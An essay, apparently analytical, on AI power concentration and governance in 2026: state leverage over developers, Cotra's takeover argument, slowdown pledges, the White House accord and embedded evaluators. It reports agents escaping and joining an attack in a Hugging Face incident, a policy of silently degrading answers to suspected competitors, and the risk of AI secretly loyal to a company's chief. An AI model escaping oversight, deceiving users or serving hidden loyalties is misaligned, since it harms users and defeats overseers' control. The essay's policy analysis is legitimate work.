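An AI company has no territory, army or nuclear weapons. Its home government can tax, license, sue or seize it. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off two of its models. American states have some of these powers too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, when the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

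Foreign governments have much less power over an American company. A small country can fine the company's local office, but it can't seize a data centre in Virginia. Segal warns that AI companies could cut a weaker state off from models or computing in a dispute over taxes or content rules. They could also set technical and safety standards that leave governments little room to set their own.

Even a home government has less power over a company in practice than in law if it needs the company's product. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic, but any punishment that stopped it from supplying Claude would also have disrupted those operations.

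In July 2026 an Indian news agency summarised an article by Emanuele Rossi for the Politeia Research Foundation that warns about Western dependence on private AI companies (Free Press Journal, *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*). Rossi writes that at the G7 summit in France that June, OpenAI's Sam Altman held bilateral meetings with heads of government under a protocol normally kept for states. That is weak evidence of power, since leaders also meet people who want favours from them.

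Rossi's point about alliances is stronger. An ally that builds American AI into shared defences depends on a company it does not own and a foreign government that can restrict the company's exports. Rossi also warns that the West's lead over China may be shorter than the time armies need to put a new model to use. If the lead is eight months and procurement takes two years, a Western army will receive the model long after China has one as good.

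### Could a company overpower a state?

Cotra argued in June 2026 that the leading AI company could gain the power of a nation state. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People will need AI to protect them from AI, for example to repair software as fast as other systems find flaws in it. Police forces and armies will come to depend on it.
2. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a far larger lead in ability.
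3. The leading company's AI could then be so far ahead that neither human institutions nor competitors' AI could defend against it.
4. The company could sell the government AI that is loyal to its chief executive, or keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons.

The dependence in the first step has already begun in cyber defence. In the second step, as with countries, the same lead in months is worth more to a company when progress is faster. If progress were 1,000-fold a year, a company three months ahead would lead by a factor of 5.6.

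The third step is the hardest to accept. A system that is 5.6 times ahead on some measure of research progress might still be checkable, just as an auditor can catch a cleverer fraudster. Cotra herself says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves around the time it matches people at AI research.

As for the last step, Fearon points out that states need factories to make weapons. A company would too, and it would have to build them in a country whose government could inspect them. AI that is secretly loyal to the company is the more worrying route, because it needs no factories and the government would install it in its own offices. But a government that adopts AI gradually has time to test it.

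The main objection is that the government would step in long before any of this happened. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what frontier AI is trained to do. The estimate by nonplus, in which most of the risk involves a head of government, is consistent with this view.

The objection assumes that officials find out in time. Fable 5 was already on sale when they restricted it, and they would have had less evidence to act on if Anthropic hadn't released it. Nationalisation also wouldn't disperse the power, as Linch acknowledges. It would give that power to a government that already has an army, and a rival state might find that more frightening than an independent company whose loyalty to Washington was in doubt.

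Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell to anyone the models they use internally, which would prevent a secret lead. She also suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance. She also considers trying to keep several companies level, but notes that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe.

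Selling every internal model to anyone would make it harder for a company to dominate a state, but easier for a criminal to obtain a powerful model. Much of the argument about concentration is about which danger is worse.

### Keeping dangerous AI in few hands

If only a few companies can build frontier AI, they should find it easier to reach an agreement, and outsiders should find it easier to watch them. Suppose an agreement fails if any member breaks it, and each member has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, independently of the others. An agreement among six companies then has a 74 per cent chance of holding, and one among twenty has a 36 per cent chance. In practice the members would watch one another, which is also easier in a small group.

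Scarcity could also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI chips as the counterpart of uranium, an input that states can count and control. They recommend three kinds of protection:

- Governments would track chips from factory to data centre, for instance with features that report a chip's location, and stop smugglers from diverting them.
- Developers would guard the files that contain their best models against thieves and disloyal staff.
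- Developers would build in safeguards that detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

They argue that all states, including rivals, have an interest in this, because any of them could be the victim of an engineered disease or an attack on its power grid. The policy could also reduce the risk of war, since a government that couldn't trace such an attack might blame another state.

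Fewer developers would mean fewer chip stocks to track and fewer places to steal a model from. But the argument is about keeping AI from terrorists, and it gives much less reason to keep it from Japan or a university. Ten states could all have frontier AI and guard it well. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a single state with superintelligence could set up a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow.

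Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that misuse is a serious danger but objects to letting a few companies decide who may work on frontier AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that let the company silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, though nothing obliged the company to do so.

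Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, citing medicine and aviation, which improved by letting many people look for mistakes. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from universities and companies would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, though he accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would let more people look for flaws, but more people could also leak a model. It could limit the risk of leaks by letting vetted researchers study a model without being able to copy it.

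Central control also creates a single point of failure. Suppose ten countries run essential services on AI, each from a different supplier, and each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure every year. On average, one country loses its services every two years, and all ten will practically never lose them together. If they all use the same supplier, the average is unchanged, but each year all ten have a 5 per cent chance of losing their services at once. None could help the others, and some might suspect an attack. The Fable order was a mild case of this, because customers around the world lost the model at the same time.

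### The pledges to slow down

The events of 2026 test whether a few companies can agree. A staff letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown that developers could lose control of what they had already built. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents escaped, that hundreds of them joined the attack, and that the escaped agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board.

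Amodei proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman endorsed the idea and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same "employee-like" access as Anthropic.

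Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can see, which is the situation Cotra fears. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

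Critics questioned Amodei's position in the industry as well as his plan. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for the race to slow down. An agreement to slow down tends to benefit whoever is ahead. That is a reason to want someone other than the leading companies to set the pace, even if Amodei's worries are sincere.

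American competition law treats agreements among a few competitors with suspicion, even though a small group makes such agreements practical. Holland & Knight warn that a joint slowdown could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output or innovation. Sharing safety information is much less risky. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy from American regulators lets competitors exchange technical details of cyber threats but doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

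Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

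In October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request "a ruse". Whether an agreement to slow down needs special legal protection was still an open question on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to its contributors.

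### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he instead signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists what each company undertook to have:

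- internal controls that monitor its models, including for attempts to break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no limit on the pace of development, and companies evidently find it easier to agree on audits than on speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different checks. Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for an industry-wide slowdown, welcomed the accord as "a significant positive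 step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The government's role remained small. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, and describes the accord as a step towards lighter regulation. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Ferguson, who had publicly distrusted the companies' request for an exemption, is one of its leaders, so the companies would have to persuade him.

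### What the companies had done by December

| What company leaders promised | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators | Six outside evaluators inside the company since October |
| OpenAI: the same access | A narrower pilot with four organisations |
| Joint limits on the pace of progress | No settled legal route |
| Six companies: outside auditors and board committees | Deadlines of 31 December and 31 January |

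Anthropic went furthest, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval.

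Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information from METR's reports, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. These terms are much better than a private review, but the description of them comes from Anthropic, and only METR's reports will show how well they work.

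Funding is a weak point of independent evaluation. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially, but in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) it announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Having that much at stake in the partnership gives Accenture a reason not to embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

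OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo won the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

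Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

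The White House accord had mainly produced deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

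There is less evidence that anyone slowed down because of the pledges. The clearest slowdown came before the pledges, when OpenAI, acting alone, paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that this draws others into the race. Evaluators inside a company can check whether it follows its safety rules, but that won't slow the race unless the rules limit how fast the company may go.

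### Developers outside the agreements

The six signatories include the five leading American developers, but no Chinese company signed. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also run it without the developer's safeguards.

This matters least for accidents. If METR helps Anthropic catch an agent breaking into other companies' systems, the benefit doesn't depend on what happens in China. For misuse, the American companies' safeguards give defenders time until an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability. The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that defenders still had some of that time in 2026.

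A slowdown is much easier to undermine. Suppose a follower is eight months behind and the leaders halve their speed. If the follower continues at the old speed, it catches up in 16 months. The leaders make eight months' progress in that time, so they gain eight extra months for safety work. If they stop completely, the follower catches up in eight months, and they again gain eight. However much they slow down, the extra time they can gain before losing the lead equals the length of the lead.

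Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". Rossi cites an American government estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading American models by about eight months, whereas DeepSeek's own tests suggest about two months. If Chinese developers keep up their present speed, even an eight-month lead is too short to provide the extra time Amodei wants.

They might not, since they learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also supports restrictions on China's access to chips and measures against unauthorised distillation, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake.

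But these restrictions make the last part of his plan, agreement with authoritarian states, harder to achieve. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports. A slower American advance could reduce the fear that leads to preventive attacks or the sabotage envisaged in MAIM, but this is less likely if Beijing thinks the purpose is to keep China behind.

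China would have more reason to slow down if it could check that the American companies had done so. METR's terms at Anthropic offer a partial template, because they let outsiders assess risks without automatic access to the model's architecture. That matters because China's fear of revealing technical secrets is one of the main obstacles to inspections. But METR is an American organisation, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept its word. Each side would need to admit evaluators whom the other trusts, and the new US–China dialogue would be an obvious place to negotiate that.
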